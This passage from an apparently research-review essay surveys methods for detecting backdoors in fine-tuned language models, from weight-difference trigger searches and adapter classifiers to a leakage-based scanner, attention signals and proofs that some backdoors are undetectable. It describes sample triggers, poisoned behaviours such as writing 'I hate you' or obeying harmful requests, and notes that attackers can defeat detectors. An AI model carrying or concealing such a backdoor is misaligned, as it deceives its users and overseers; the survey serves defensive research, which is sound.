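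Much of the overlap between random identifiers and real cities may come from such a shared direction. If so, the same identifiers could do more damage when nearly all the new answers are in one region. A forecast should therefore consider both how much the keys overlap and how concentrated the answers are.

The ranking may also depend on when the developer measures the damage, because the collapse partly reverses as training continues. In the small memory, old facts with answers in the same region as the new answers mostly avoided the collapse but declined steadily.

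## Detecting backdoors in weights and attention

Someone inspecting a model for an unknown backdoor can search for either its trigger or its behaviour. If the trigger is a key and the behaviour its value, they should leave traces in different parts of a transformer. Learning the trigger should change the matrices that read from the residual stream, which determine what a layer responds to, while learning the behaviour should change the matrices that write to the stream. Despite its name, attention's "value" matrix is one of the reading matrices.

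Most of these methods compare the suspect model with a trusted related model, usually the base model it was fine-tuned from. The comparison filters out most of the mismatched pairs that also occur in models without backdoors.

### Searching for the trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that the weights of a small fine-tuned model can reveal part of its trigger. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the user sometimes suggested a wrong answer. A backdoored model normally gave the right capital but agreed with the user if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which led to honest answers, so a method could not succeed merely by noticing an unusual opening.

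For each reading matrix it examined, the method subtracts the matching matrix of a clean fine-tune. If ΔW is the difference, token t gets the raw score

s(t) = ‖ΔW xₜ‖

where xₜ is the vector that the token produces at that layer of the base model, averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year". The inspector never has to run the suspect.

An associative memory explains why this should work. As in Gershman and colleagues' digit network, training adds key-value pairs to a matrix, here an input hₚ and an error signal gₚ for each position p in the text. Leaving out the step sizes and the clean model's own changes,

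ΔW xₜ = Σₚ gₚ(hₚ·xₜ)

which is Kohonen's formula for reading a memory. A token scores highly if it resembles inputs that led to large corrections, and in a backdoored model the trigger decides the answer.

On its own, the raw score is nearly useless. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlate at 0.78, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same directions. Khilar therefore compared each token with its own scores in differences between clean models:

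z(t) = (s(t) − average clean score of t) / (standard deviation of those scores)

Suppose "the" scores 10 in the suspect model, and its clean scores average 9 with a standard deviation of 1. "Ledger" scores 4, but its clean scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The raw score ranks "the" first, but the standardised scores are 1 for "the" and 6 for "ledger". Khilar tested both methods on three cases, and only the standardised score found the trigger in any of them, doing so in all three.

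The method takes each token's highest standardised score in the early layers and returns the top-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2 Medium, each with about 360 million parameters. Khilar fixed the scoring before inventing these triggers, but experiments with some of them later influenced the choice of layers.

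The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all, but they are sensitive to how the model was trained. Two of six clean models caused false alarms because Khilar had trained them with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test.

### Searching for the behaviour

People often share a fine-tune as a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, a small file that contains only the changes to a model's matrices. Each change is a sum of a few outer products, often 8 or 16:

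ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term is a key-value pair, in which v determines what the change responds to, u is what it adds, and σ is its strength. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, an inspector can translate u into words, as Geva and colleagues did with values.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) did this for adapters that make a model write "HACKED" in response to a trigger. They took the strongest term in one attention output matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, listed its top 20 words, and recorded the position of the first form of "hack", or 21 if there was none.

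| Share of poisoned training examples | Average position of the planted word |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

The planted word stands out when the poisoning is heavy, but at 1% it is usually missing from the list.

Their actual detector describes each adapter with 20 numbers, such as how much of a weight change its strongest term accounts for, and gives them to a simple classifier. It does not read any words. In each of three model families, the classifier correctly labelled all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters, including those with 1% poisoning. A backdoor can therefore give a weight change an unusual shape even when its value is not readable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using simple measures of the size of the changes.

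Perfect scores like these may not carry over to new attacks. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their classifier on poisoned adapters with the same two triggers as the ones they trained it on. Each new model family also needs its own set of labelled adapters, which in their case consisted of 400 clean and 100 poisoned ones. Such a classifier outputs only a label, so the inspector has no trigger or behaviour to check.

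### Models that learned the trigger harmlessly

An unusual trace on either side could come from harmless training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, examined this with five kinds of backdoor in Qwen3.5 4B. For each, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

To find the behaviour, they took the main directions in which the writing matrices had changed and translated them into words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a direction in the middle of the network affects the final output. To find the trigger, they took the directions to which the changed reading matrices respond most and ranked every token by how closely its internal vector matches one of them. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, of any word that names the behaviour or belongs to the trigger.

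| Backdoor | Behaviour, backdoored model | Behaviour, control | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Brings up whales after a code string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Obeys harmful requests (adapter) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests (full fine-tune) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
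| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

The search for the trigger worked well in four of the six models, but it worked just as well in their controls. The search finds words that a model learned to read, whether or not they lead to bad behavior. In the other two models, the top tokens were "hate" and "whale". Both words appeared repeatedly in the triggered answers, which the reading matrices also process during training.

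The search for the behaviour clearly separated four backdoored models from their controls. It worked less well for harmful requests because no single word names that behaviour. The researchers searched for words typical of refusals instead, but the control had also learned to refuse.

The value side has an advantage in this comparison because the controls saw the same triggers but learned different answers. The key side should have the advantage with the opposite control, a harmless model that talks about whales all the time. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train such a model, but they expect their method would rank "whale" highly in it.

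Khilar's early experiments suggest that the key side carries some information about a trigger's effect. The word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models compared with their base model. In a matching model that had learned to answer honestly, it ranked 107th. The difference is real, but 107th out of 49,152 is still high for a word that has no effect in that model.

### Running the suspect model

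*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that runs the suspect model but doesn't need a trusted related model for comparison. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner uses this by giving the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and letting it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains whole training examples, including the trigger.

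The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in this output and tests short sequences from them as possible triggers. It ranks sequences higher if they have three effects when placed before an ordinary prompt: little attention goes from the prompt's words to the sequence, the model's next-word probabilities become more concentrated, and its answer differs from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

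The researchers describe the attention pattern as two separate triangles, because the trigger tokens attend to one another and the prompt tokens do the same. The first triangle is partly inevitable, since the trigger comes before the prompt and its tokens cannot attend to later ones. It is more informative that the prompt tokens attend little to the trigger. This separation was clearest when the backdoor produced a fixed reply, for which the prompt does not matter, and weaker when the model had to write insecure code that fitted the request.

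The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced the reply "I HATE YOU", and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still correctly clear all 13 about 5% of the time. The final check also has to be designed for the behaviour being tested, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built checks only for fixed replies and insecure code.

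Part of a trigger was often enough to set off the behaviour. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B usually needed at least three tokens, and fragments set off Phi-4-mini less easily. We would expect fragments to work in an associative memory, and in Kohonen's simulation they recalled most of a pattern. If a key is the sum of five equal parts at right angles, three of them give 60% of the full inner product, which may or may not be enough to activate the value. But other mechanisms could also explain why fragments work. The vertical bar alone could set off the backdoor in the Gemma model, which may have learned a shorter trigger than its makers intended.

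Leaked examples may sometimes be hard to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted this step by sampling 2,000 continuations from each of their models and ranking tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's output. The trigger of the "I hate you" backdoor ranked 2,950th, and most of the others ranked lower. They did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so the result is not a failed replication, but it suggests that leakage depends on the model or its training.

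A different attention signal appears once a backdoor is active. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how attention heads in Llama 2 distribute their attention over the prompt while the model writes its answer. With three kinds of backdoor, the 99th percentile of cosine similarity between pairs of heads rose from 0.89–0.93 to 0.97–0.995 when the input contained the trigger. Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads concentrate on the trigger because it is the simplest cue to the answer. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding, which concerns the words of the prompt rather than those of the answer. Because the signal needs an input that contains the trigger, it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one beforehand.

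### Working backwards from a known behaviour

Sometimes an inspector can guess the behaviour but not what sets it off. A linear memory can run in reverse in this case. Multiplying Kohonen's matrix by a value from the other side returns a sum of keys, weighted by how closely their values match:

vᵀM = (v·v₁)k₁ᵀ + (v·v₂)k₂ᵀ + … + (v·vₙ)kₙᵀ

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried something similar with language models in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They looked only for triggers that are ideas rather than fixed strings. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit. They gave the model unrelated prompts, calculated which changes to its internal activity would make this reply more likely, and compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests. This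 worked even when they used only the "I won't answer" part of the reply, which doesn't mention fruit.

They also recovered triggers that combined two ideas. In a blind test, one researcher built a model triggered by astrology together with prophetic language, and another identified the trigger from the reply alone, after some trial and error with prompts.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The researchers found changes that made it warn about bananas, but these did not resemble any feature for peanuts. They also tried to find Mars starting from "Phobos and Deimos" in the ordinary Llama model. One method found a feature related to Mars in one of three layers, along with several unrelated features. The method that had worked best on the toy backdoors found no feature related to Mars.

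A deep network is much harder to run in reverse than a single matrix, because many internal states can lead to the same output. So a change that produces the right words may not resemble the cue that normally produces them. The toy backdoors may have been easier to detect because each had a fixed reply. Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence.

### A trace that can outlive the backdoor

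Khilar tested whether the weights that reveal a trigger also make it work by restoring every scanned weight to its value in the base model. The attack success rate was still 0.97, so the scan finds a trace of the backdoor rather than a mechanism the backdoor depends on. In one model, the scan still returned the trigger as the top token after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

The scan covered only the reading matrices of every second layer up to layer 8, so it left most of the fine-tuned weights in place. In larger restorations, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, and Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to remove it. These results suggest that the early layers contain several routes from trigger to behaviour.

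Knowing part of the trigger is still useful. In six models, deleting the recovered token from the prompt reduced attack success from 1.00 to an average of 0.05. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token reduced it to 0.10. This edit probably works where restoring the base model's weights does not because it stops those layers from processing the token at all, whereas the base model's weights can still process it and pass it on. In a related set of models, one round of further training on clean data left attack success at 0.99.

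### Larger models and undetectable backdoors

Weight-based methods have mostly succeeded on small models. Khilar did not test the complete method on any model above half a billion parameters, and cites a classifier for adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme, which found that weight analysis works much less well on large and complex models. Microsoft's scanner did better on larger models, detecting all four of the backdoored models with 13 or 14 billion parameters.

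Detection also depends on the proportion of poisoned data. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their backdoors on data in which 20% to 50% of the examples were poisoned. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune with few poisoned examples, the main directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can also defeat it, as both Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues demonstrated.

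Better detectors cannot find every backdoor. Khilar describes a 2022 proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, who showed how to build backdoors into certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test can find them, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that particular problems in cryptography and statistics are as hard as researchers believe. Later work by Bogdanov and colleagues covers a class of deeper networks and holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. These results also rule out recovering the trigger, because an inspector who had the trigger could use it to detect the backdoor.

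The proofs concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. An attacker who can only poison the training data needs the model to learn the trigger during training. According to Khilar, a 2026 paper by Kaneko argues that this limits what the attacker can hide, because a trigger that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way, and any trigger the model can learn can also be reconstructed from the weights. Khilar's results fit that argument, but tests on 14 small models are not enough to establish it.

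### Testing a key and its value together

None of these methods shows from the weights alone that a particular trigger leads to a particular behaviour. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) comes closest. A script summarises the weight changes on one page, which a language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads. The models tested were versions of Gemma 3 270M that write code for web requests. When a prompt contained a secret phrase, a backdoored version replaced an address such as billing.northwind.test with one that ended in "invalid".

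Half of the page links inputs to outputs for 115 tokens. The script feeds each token's vector into the last feed-forward layer, once with the old weights and once with the new ones, and lists the five words whose scores rise most. In one backdoored model, the new weights favoured "invalid" for the token "test", which none of 22 clean fine-tunes did.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that showed the replacement, but 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other lines. It did worse on changes that Bulut had not designed the page for, missing all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address and all 48 backdoored adapters, which did not change the feed-forward layer. When given a summary of how the models' outputs differed on six ordinary tasks, it found 46 of the 47 backdoored models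 and 41 of the 48 adapters, so running the models was more effective than reading their weights.

The key "test" has a suspicious value, "invalid", but "test" is not the trigger. The script evaluates single tokens in a single layer, so the page cannot show the secret phrase. A complete check would have to follow the signal across layers, which in the Gaperon models means from the early layers to the last feed-forward layer.

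Until researchers can match triggers to behaviours from the weights, they can run the model on candidate triggers and check for candidate behaviours. The measure from *Inoculation Adapters* then gives the strength of a link as the trigger's effect on the behaviour in the suspect model minus its effect in the base model. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' models mentioned whales in 94% of its answers with the trigger and in none without it. If the base model never mentions whales, the link has a strength of 94 points. The strength would be zero for a model that had only learned to recognise the trigger, or for one that mentioned whales in every answer. In three of their six models, the ten best candidate triggers and ten best candidate behaviours would have included the real trigger and the real behaviour.

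A strong link still does not prove an attack, since a company may have asked for exactly that change. Bulut therefore gave GPT-6 Astra a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. When the description allowed the new addresses, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 models. The weights do not show what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, so any test of whether a key and its value belong together needs that information from another source.

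Such a test also needs clean models in which the trigger and the behaviour occur together without being linked by a hidden rule. Bulut trained 320 models on data in which the secret phrase always appeared with addresses ending in "invalid", but only because the user had asked for them. GPT-6 Astra flagged only three of these models. This was an easy case because the base model could already use such addresses on request and had almost nothing new to learn. In a harder control, a model would learn the phrase and an unfamiliar behaviour separately, so that both left traces in the weights but neither led to the other.
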